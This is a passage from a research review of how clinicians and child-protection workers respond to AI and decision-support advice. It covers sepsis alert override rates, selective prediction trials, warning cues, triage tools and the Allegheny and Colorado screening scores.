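These puzzles differ from clinical work, where a radiologist can look at the mammogram. Many of the imaginary programs also flagged at least half of all healthy women, and the participants were volunteers at a conference with a few minutes to spare. Still, the errors suggest that software should calculate the probability instead of leaving it to the reader. Branch and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the number shown were a true probability. As Pesapane points out, a score of 87 need not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Even true probabilities may not be enough, since the radiologists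 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw them and were no more accurate on average.

Software can also turn risk estimates into advice about treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting a model's estimates to 228 US critical care physicians. The model estimates a patient's risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose complex cases because the model had performed worse in such cases. Five specialists rated every treatment option without seeing the model's output, and the researchers counted the top-rated options as optimal.

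| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, significantly better than with options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the two less directive formats to give physicians more room to think. No format was significantly better than giving no advice.

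Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, for example by keeping the fluid plan and changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians reconsidered the patient's case when a recommendation conflicted with their own plan. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", although only seven participants made such comments.

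Physicians still sometimes simply deferred to the advice, however. They chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Advice about what to avoid could also do harm. When the list of options to avoid was poor, the share of physicians choosing a listed option fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though the list could include good treatments.

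### Withholding doubtful predictions

Software could also withhold a prediction that is likely to mislead, a design known as selective prediction. Researchers have usually tested it in simulations that assume people decide as if they had no AI when the prediction is withheld. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

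The clinicians chose treatments for patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or a combination of these. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the next six, an AI gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group saw every score. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead.

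The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. No hospital could select so accurately, so the trial shows how clinicians respond to silence under nearly ideal conditions. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was marked for withholding:

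| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions was better than showing them, but only because it reduced unnecessary treatments. Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when a wrong prediction was withheld as when it was shown, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

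The researchers suggest two reasons why a missing prediction might reassure a clinician. The first is that clinicians may take it to mean that the condition is absent. Most alert systems work this way. A hospital's sepsis software, for example, gives no alert for patients it rates as low risk. Before starting, clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may not have absorbed this.

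The other possible reason is that the AI kept showing its scores for the remaining conditions. A high pneumonia score could explain a patient's breathlessness, so a clinician may stop looking for heart failure. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, the AI withheld all of its output instead of part of it, and this did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

Reassurance does not fully explain the results. If withheld predictions simply made a condition seem less likely, clinicians should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but the rates were 41% and 40%. These estimates are imprecise, so a real fall could have gone undetected. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions, which would be unexpected if they felt reassured.

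Experience may help people understand the message. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by two points among those who had. But the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Warning cues

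A warning leaves the advice on the screen but gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it. The team that ran the chatbot trial in Pakistan tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six vignettes to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

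One part of the design told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, to correct their general expectations. The other part drew their attention to particular recommendations by showing an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each one, based on the average of three language models from different families. A control group saw the recommendations alone.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, which includes both a trivial gain and a very large one. The 7.6-point gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the group's first trial, although the two trials used different models.

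The trial does not show which cue helped. The traffic light more likely did, because a general accuracy figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations and so cannot help a physician tell them apart. But physicians may have deferred to the light instead of examining the advice. Deferring works as long as the three models detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that ChatGPT makes unprompted, because language models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes.

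### Separate roles for the AI and the reader

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol would rather change who does which work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their editorial in *Radiology*. Their case rests on the poor results of joint decisions. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says. They propose three arrangements:

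- The AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly calculated that most chest X-rays should go to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Records from German breast screening offer some support. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists read these too. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read them, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the share of women recalled for more tests 15% lower.

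Radiologists already spent less time on the examinations the software tagged as normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those it left unclassified. Some of that difference probably reflects easier images. But if radiologists barely check an examination once software has tagged it as normal, removing the radiologist would take away less human scrutiny than it seems.

The strongest objection is that nobody could catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone. The German calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before, but Jabbour and colleagues found that people may not behave as if they were working alone when an AI leaves a decision to them. Radiologists who received only the examinations that software had not cleared would know that cancer was more common in this group of examinations, and might raise more false alarms,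 as readers did in the Swedish screening experiment.

Giving the AI the first or last step does not remove its influence either. If it prepares the background and leaves out a symptom, the radiologist may make an omission error before looking at the scan. If it drafts the report, the radiologist still has to notice its mistakes. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and they expect hospitals to combine the arrangements.

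### Changes that reduce only the harmful deference

Asking people to decide before seeing the advice mostly changes how much weight they give to advice in general, so if it helps them reject wrong advice, it is likely to make them reject some correct advice too. Boxes on X-rays helped physicians use correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. To do both, a change has to help reviewers judge whether a particular recommendation is correct.

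The mammography heatmaps come closest to reducing deference to altered recommendations while keeping the benefit of good ones. They halved how often radiologists followed altered recommendations. When the recommendations were unaltered, radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. However, the study included only six radiologists.

The traffic light might do the same for chatbot advice, but the 7.6-point gain is an average over all six vignettes and could hide a loss on the three with sound recommendations. Researchers also inserted the errors in both experiments. Heatmaps and second models may protect less against mistakes the software makes on its own, since a heatmap can come from the same faulty analysis and a second model can make the same error.

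## Override rates of alerts and scores in working hospitals

Hospital software usually records when an alert appeared and which buttons the user clicked. These logs hold far more decisions than any experiment, and staff made those decisions about real patients, using software that made mistakes at its ordinary rate. Researchers use the logs to calculate how often staff override the software, but the result depends heavily on what they count as a response and which alerts they include.

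### What counts as a response

Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area use the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which looks for early signs of sepsis. When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the doctor's patient list. The doctor can open it to see why the software raised the alert, along with the estimated risks of severe sepsis and death, and then record whether the patient currently has sepsis.

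Doctors don't have to respond to an alert that appears as an icon. One doctor may overlook it, another may see it and think it wrong, and a third may examine the patient and order antibiotics without returning to the alert. The log records no response in all three cases. Fewer alerts go unanswered when a pop-up blocks the screen until the user closes it, but people can close it without reading it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, accept three forms of override: non-response, dismissal, and clicking "acknowledge" without acting. Two hospitals whose staff behave identically could therefore publish different override rates.

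Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. Researchers later went through the records and identified sepsis in 9,805 visits, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033, or 82%. Clinicians answered 28,243 of the alerts (89%) and confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of those (38%). These counts yield at least six different rates of neglect or disagreement:

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
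|---|---|---|
| Alerts with no answer within an hour | 14,823 of 31,591 | 47% |
| Alerts with no answer at all | 3,348 of 31,591 | 11% |
| Answered alerts that clinicians dismissed | 17,599 of 28,243 | 62% |
| All alerts that clinicians did not confirm | 20,947 of 31,591 | 66% |
| Answered alerts on patients with sepsis that clinicians dismissed | about 2,200 of 7,600 | 29% |
| Patients with sepsis who had no confirmed alert | 4,417 of 9,805 | 45% |

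The last row includes 1,772 patients whom TREWS never flagged. An override rate covers only alerts that appeared, so it leaves out every case in which a missing alert might have led to an omission error.

### How many overrides to expect

Only a quarter of the TREWS alerts were for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later definition. Clinicians dismissed 62% of the alerts they answered, but would have dismissed about 73% if they had answered every one correctly by that definition. Their high override rate therefore doesn't show that they relied on the alerts too little.

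The developers also influenced the rate by setting the threshold at each hospital to catch 80% of past sepsis cases. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms, so careful clinicians would have dismissed a larger share of the alerts.

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the answered alerts on patients with sepsis, compared with about 25% of those on patients without it. Judged by whether the patient had sepsis, they wrongly dismissed about 2,200 alerts and wrongly confirmed about 5,300. The wrongly confirmed alerts may have led to unnecessary antibiotics, but the TREWS researchers had no way to measure over-prescription and left it to later work.

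Neither count reliably measures mistakes. TREWS had doctors judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so they could rightly dismiss an alert on a patient who developed sepsis the next day. They could also rightly confirm an early case and treat it before it damaged the patient's organs, and that case might never meet the definition later used to count cases. That definition relied partly on orders that show a doctor suspected infection. A doctor who dismisses an alert may order fewer tests, which makes the patient less likely to count as a case of sepsis and the dismissal less likely to count as a mistake.

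Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article attributes the low rate to alert fatigue, workload and the model's many false alarms. The rate is far below the 89% response to TREWS, but acknowledging an alert and recording a diagnosis are different actions, and the systems also differed in design and in the support hospitals gave them.

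A response rate of 13% is good evidence of neglect, but the harm depends on what staff ignored. In an evaluation of one widely used sepsis system, only 2.4% of alerts were correct. Nurses who ignored every alert would be right about 98% of the time but would lose all benefit from the correct ones.

### Which alerts clinicians answer and which they wrongly dismiss

The TREWS researchers studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians answered 80% of these alerts within three hours. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely to do so than staff on other wards, after adjustment for other factors, and clinicians who had recently answered another alert were also 22% more likely. Prompt answers were more common for patients over 70 and for alerts between 7am and 3pm, and less common on units that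 had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

A separate analysis examined dismissals that were probably mistaken. It covered 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians answered within three hours and who then had a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in ways that made the case harder to interpret. Emergency staff and recent users of TREWS were less likely to dismiss alerts.

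Some of this is sensible. A patient without the usual symptoms is less likely to have sepsis, so a doctor should need a stronger alert to be convinced. But a correct alert is also most useful for these patients, because the doctor is least likely to find their sepsis unaided.

The effect of the time of day is harder to justify. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients with sepsis during evening and night shifts, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' condition. Theories of automation bias predict that busy reviewers will follow advice more, but these clinicians seem to have rejected it more. The effort involved may explain the difference. Accepting the advice is easiest in a typical laboratory task, whereas a doctor who confirms a sepsis alert takes on further documentation and treatment. The researchers suggest that busy staff saw dismissal as the quicker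 option.

### Early confirmation and mortality

A larger TREWS study covered 590,736 monitored patients and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the software flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14% rather than 18%. Among patients the software also marked as high risk, the reduction was 4.5 points, with a much wider interval of 0.8 to 8.3.

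Clinicians, not the researchers, chose which alerts to confirm early, and the comparison group consisted of patients whose alerts they dismissed, answered late or never answered. Suppose that 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have a more confusing illness and a 20% risk. If clinicians quickly confirm the alerts for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, mortality will be 13.3% among the 1,200 patients with confirmed alerts and 17.5% among the other 800, even if the alerts change nobody's treatment.

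The TREWS researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which would remove this kind of gap if their measurements captured all the relevant differences. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, nevertheless rates the study at serious risk of bias. It suggests that clinicians respond faster to patients who are more obviously unwell or more clearly infected, and on better-staffed shifts. Better staffing would make the alerts look more effective than they were, but faster responses to sicker patients could hide a real benefit, because those patients die more often.

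Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, argue that the missing factor is ordinary care. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. They also tend to treat those patients sooner, whether or not software raises an alert. In the TREWS study, 75% of patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed had a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, compared with 61% of the others.

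To test the idea, Nemati and colleagues applied an invented alert system that contained no AI to the records of two groups of emergency patients. They simulated repeated coin flips from the time each patient arrived, and the first head set the time of the "alert". They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a "study arm" and everyone else into a "control arm". As in the TREWS study, they included only patients with sepsis who received their first antibiotic after the alert.

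| | Study arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital group: deaths | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| First hospital group: median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Second hospital group: deaths | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Second hospital group: median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

Doctors did not see these alerts, so the alerts could not have saved any patients. The difference in mortality remained after Nemati and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and lactate level. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all.

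The exercise shows that such a gap can arise without any benefit from an alert. It does not show how much of the TREWS gap arose this way, because Nemati and colleagues built the link with lactate testing into their own groups, and real clinicians consider much more when they confirm an alert. The TREWS researchers replied that the critique made unrealistic assumptions about clinicians' behaviour that did not match their data. Both sides have financial interests. Johns Hopkins and two of the TREWS researchers are entitled to revenue from a licence with Bayesian Health, and two of the critics co-founded the start-up Healcisio.

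For patients with sepsis, the adjusted median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or did not respond promptly. A doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to confirm the alert and order antibiotics around the same time, so part of this difference, too, would exist without TREWS.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing all patients who could have triggered an alert, however the doctor responded. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies of mortality and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one (confidence interval 9% to 29%). The 2026 systematic review also describes a before-and-after study of a different AI sepsis model, which found a 17% relative reduction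 in mortality after adjusting for patient mix, season and long-term trends. These results make a real benefit more plausible, but hospitals that introduce alerts may also train staff and reorganise sepsis care at the same time, which could explain part of the reduction.

Randomisation deals with that objection. In the SCREEN trial, described by Critical Care Reviews, five hospitals in Saudi Arabia switched on a simple sepsis alert in different wards at different times, while comparison wards had masked alerts. The masked alerts identified patients who would have triggered a warning, so researchers could compare patients without sorting them by how their doctors responded.

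### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals used simpler alerts long before they had machine learning, such as a prescribing system's warning that two drugs interact. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with TREWS users, describes a pop-up that one hospital used previously. It appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ failure, regardless of how the patient looked to the doctor.

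Clinicians often do not use the advice that decision-support systems give them. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 60 study groups in which average uptake was 34.2%. That average covers many kinds of software, so it is a poor guide to the override rate for any particular drug alert.

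People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because they see too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to see how researchers recognise it. Only one review gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates and ten reported acceptance rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate, meaning the clinician had good reason to reject the alert.

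Judging whether an override was appropriate usually requires clinicians to review patients' records against a set of criteria. This matters because the alerts that staff override most often may not be the ones with the highest share of inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues cite a study of outpatient prescribing alerts in which drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall.

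They doubt that fatigue explains this result, because tired prescribers who dismissed everything would override all types of alert at similar rates. The prescribers in that study may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were, perhaps because the warnings did not make the danger clear. A hospital that responded by removing alerts could lose some important ones, while clearer warnings about severe interactions might solve the problem.

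Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated the measure. It can count inappropriate acceptances as well as inappropriate overrides, which is an advantage because a doctor who accepted every drug warning would have an override rate of zero but might still deprive patients of drugs they needed.

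### Changes over years and over a shift

Researchers can use dated logs to see whether staff become more or less inclined to follow a system. Radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospital records rejected fewer of the software's positive findings in their second year than at first. In their review of 67 papers on decision support in hospitals, Newton and colleagues found signs that staff instead become less inclined to follow these systems over time.

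In the first six months after a system was introduced, clinicians often complained that they did not understand it or lacked the resources to use it. Later in the first year, their skills improved and concerns about the data behind the recommendations began to appear. Studies conducted after two to five years often described clinicians who combined recommendations with their own judgement and rejected those that conflicted with it. According to Newton and colleagues, this supports the theory that experience helps users recognise a system's limitations.

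Rejecting advice that conflicts with their own view is an improvement only if clinicians are usually right in those cases, and the review did not measure that. Only six of the papers covered the period from two to five years of use, compared with 28 for the first six months. The later papers also described different systems, some of which may have stayed in use because clinicians liked them. Just over half of the studies used surveys or questionnaires, and only 19% analysed system data. The review excluded another 196 papers because they did not report how long the system had been in use.

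Doctors' use of a tool can also change within a few hours. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports on a trial published in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a system based on several language models that advises emergency doctors. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units for four weeks, with SHAKED available in only one. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift.

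At that rate, a doctor who opened the system for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so poor advice does not seem to explain the decline. Yesil attributes it to fatigue, but doctors late in a shift may also have fuller waiting rooms, or may already know their patients well enough to do without help. Doctors still used SHAKED selectively, and their odds of opening it were nearly three times as high for radiology consultations.

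Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because doctors used the system so little by the end, the trial is better evidence of whether they will seek its advice than of what happens when they receive it. A doctor who never opens the system cannot defer to it or override it, so an analysis of only the times it was opened would miss the main problem of low use.

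### Triage levels and deterioration scores

Nurses in emergency departments decide how urgently each new patient needs care, usually on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that estimates three risks from a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems. If the risk of needing critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the chance of admission to hospital. The nurse sees the recommendation with a written explanation and may choose another level.

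A single override rate for triage would combine two very different decisions. A nurse who moves a patient from level 3 to the more urgent level 2 risks delaying someone else's treatment, while moving a patient from 2 to 3 risks leaving a seriously ill person in the waiting room. A hospital would need to count the two separately and compare each with what later happened to the patients.

*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites agreement rates of 76% to 92% between AI recommendations and expert nurses' assessments, but these rates do not show what nurses do when the software disagrees with them.

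Outcomes provide some indirect evidence. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI tool were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. If the tool caused the improvement, it must have changed some of the nurses' decisions, more often for the better than for the worse, though they may still have followed some bad recommendations.

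Hospitals can also remove the step at which somebody might ignore a score. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a ward patient will become critically ill. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically summoned the hospital's rapid response team. The team attended more patients and fewer inpatients died, though other changes in the hospital could have contributed. Automatic calls also send specialists to more false alarms, and wrong scores can still mislead the team when it decides what to do at the bedside.

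### Separating deference from independent agreement

Some of the doctors who confirmed TREWS alerts would have suspected sepsis without them, so the 38% confirmation rate, like Allegheny County's concurrence rate, doesn't measure deference. The logs are better evidence of who responds, how fast and at what hours.

The software may also have drawn on the doctor's own suspicion. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If a doctor's order for a culture raises the patient's score and the doctor then confirms the alert, the alert mostly reflects the doctor's own opinion, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the same suspicion twice. TREWS's developers left antibiotics out of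 its inputs, but it still uses clinical notes and laboratory results, which also partly reflect what doctors already suspect.

Hospitals could learn more from their logs by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients have almost the same risk, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert. If doctors order antibiotics much more often for patients just above it, the alert has probably changed their decisions. The comparison would show average deference near the threshold but not which doctors deferred. Judging whether they were right to defer would require a diagnosis that does not depend on tests ordered because of the alert.

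## Child-protection hotlines: a faulty score and a randomised trial

Researchers can seldom tell from hospital logs what staff would have decided if the software had shown a different score, or none. Two American child-protection agencies provide better evidence. In Allegheny County, a software fault caused hotline workers to see wrong scores for more than two years. In a large Colorado county, researchers withheld the score for randomly chosen families.

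### Deciding which reports to investigate

US child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, involving a tenth of the country's children (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2025). Allegheny County's hotline alone takes about 15,000 calls a year (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). Agencies cannot visit every family. An investigation burdens a family that has done nothing wrong, but a missed case can end in a child's death.

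The worker has the caller's account, the county's records on everyone named in the report, and a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny's workers take 25 to 35 minutes on average to gather the information and complete a report for their supervisor. In Colorado, a team of about six discusses each report at a morning meeting and usually decides within 15 minutes.

Child maltreatment is a public health matter because it causes injuries and illness that agencies may be able to prevent. Grimon and Mills cite a lower estimate of $250,000 for its lifetime cost per affected child, about a quarter of which falls on the government through public health insurance, special education and criminal justice. The agencies' work also resembles medical screening, since they must sort a large population by risk and choose a few people for closer attention. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive software for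 this work, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The fault in Allegheny's software caused some database queries to return zero, so parts of a family's history were missing from the calculation. The scores were more often too low than too high. Workers did not know about the problem but could see the correct records in another system.

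De-Arteaga and colleagues compared displayed and recalculated scores for 11,802 referrals, each a single report that may name several children. This number excludes reports that workers had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

Workers did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory screen-in" label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the overall share of cases investigated stayed at around 45%.

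However, workers did not rely on the label alone. They investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The difference was larger for scores that were too low. A worker who relied only on the displayed score would treat two families with a 13 alike, even if one should have had an 18. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited in this range, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had recognised families with greater problems.

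Whatever score they saw, workers also investigated about the same share of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. They therefore seem to have avoided many omission errors.

The evidence on commission errors is weaker. Except at the top of the scale, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same scores. If they had recognised that the scores were inflated, they should have investigated those families less often.

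### Why workers may have caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason. If the software missed a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, a worker could still find it in the records. Many workers had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. The researchers add that the tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the records.

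The first of these conditions made the errors unusually easy to catch, because the missing information was available on another screen. A radiologist whose software misses a tumour has no such record to check and must find it in the same image.

The study was also retrospective, so the researchers could not change one condition at a time to see which mattered. In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the errors were not random, since the characteristics of a case partly predicted their size. The families with underestimated scores may have had longer records, and the calls about them may have been more alarming. Workers could then have investigated these families more often because of the calls, without noticing anything odd about the score.

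This weakens the evidence that workers corrected the score, but they clearly used other information. It is harder to know how much the wrong scores still influenced them. With correct scores, workers might have investigated 70% of the families whose risk was underestimated, instead of 60%.

### Mandatory labels and supervisors' approval

The follow-up covered 10,946 referrals from the period when the tool was in use. The displayed score was right in only 22%, too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though many of the errors were small. The mandatory label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, but only 41 referrals carried it by mistake.

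Those 41 referrals are the best test of whether the label caused commission errors, but they are too few for a firm answer. If the earlier figure of 57% came from a similar number of referrals, its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be the same as the 66% for all cases shown as mandatory.

After adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a mistaken label appeared as when it did not (p = 0.02). A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The researchers had chosen a strict threshold of 0.01, so they did not count the result as statistically significant, though it would have met the more common threshold of 0.05. Investigations of wrongly labelled families also seemed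 less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

The need for a supervisor's approval may explain it. A worker who doubted the label had to justify closing the case, while a worker who accepted it did not. At Johns Hopkins, by contrast, confirming a sepsis alert created more work, and busy doctors were more likely to dismiss correct alerts. In both places, staff may have favoured the response that took less effort.

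The follow-up rejected comparing families just above and just below the cut-off as a way to measure the label's influence. The model relies on counts and yes-or-no facts, so its scores move in jumps, and families on either side of the cut-off may differ in important ways.

### Senior and newer workers

If experience with the original records protected workers from being misled by the faulty scores, those who had worked without the tool should have corrected more of its errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested this with Allegheny referrals from December 2016 onwards. Senior workers had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 afterwards. Junior workers had started after its introduction and had also handled at least 300.

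Senior workers were far more likely than junior workers to order an investigation, even for cases with the same displayed score and similar characteristics. Junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for wrong scores.

This suggests that training without the tool was not essential, though the study might have missed a modest difference. Access to the correct records is a more plausible explanation, since both groups had it.

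Junior workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' did, but this does not prove that junior workers deferred more. A worker who investigates nearly every family will show only a weak relationship between score and decision, because their investigation rate has little room to rise at high scores. Senior workers may also have had better reasons to depart from the score, or a lower threshold for acting. Cheng and Chouldechova warn that agencies with high staff turnover could lose knowledge that their senior workers gained before the tool arrived.

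### A randomised trial in Colorado

The fault in Allegheny exposed workers to wrong scores, but it could not show whether having a score made children safer. Grimon and Mills tested that in a trial from November 2020 to March 2022, which covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. About 170 workers took part in the decisions.

The Colorado tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. The chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the new allegation, so the caller's account gives workers evidence that the tool lacks. The agency trained workers not to decide on the score alone.

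The researchers randomised households, usually through the child's mother, and intended families to keep their assignment if someone reported them again. For families in the comparison group, the team opened the same program but found no score. Everyone knew about the trial. When the score was available, teams recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of children. Actual use was probably higher, because some teams may have looked at the score without noting it.

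To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after each child's first referral. Their harm index combined six counts, including visits for injuries, urgent visits, diagnoses of maltreatment and emergency visits that better care might have prevented.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, access to the score lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children placed in foster care differed from other children by about 0.5 standard deviations. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068). Total hospital visits barely changed, so families do not seem to have avoided hospitals for fear of another report.

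### A benefit without deference

Surprisingly, seeing the score did not lead teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. They investigated about 30% of children overall, with or without the score. If the tool reduced harm, it did so without making decisions follow the score more closely.

In Allegheny, by contrast, investigations became more common for the highest-risk cases after the county introduced the tool. Colorado had no mandatory label, and its teams had to reach a unanimous decision. Both conditions could have made it easier to disregard a high score.

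Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped teams choose different children to investigate. Their main evidence is that children whom teams did not investigate had a later harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, a result of borderline significance. Randomisation should have given the groups with and without the score the same mix of children at the start, so if this difference is real, teams with the score probably left fewer endangered children uninvestigated.

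Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they investigated in the comparison group and in about 11% when the team had seen the score. The investigators did not have access to the tool. They could have read the score in the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no case of this.

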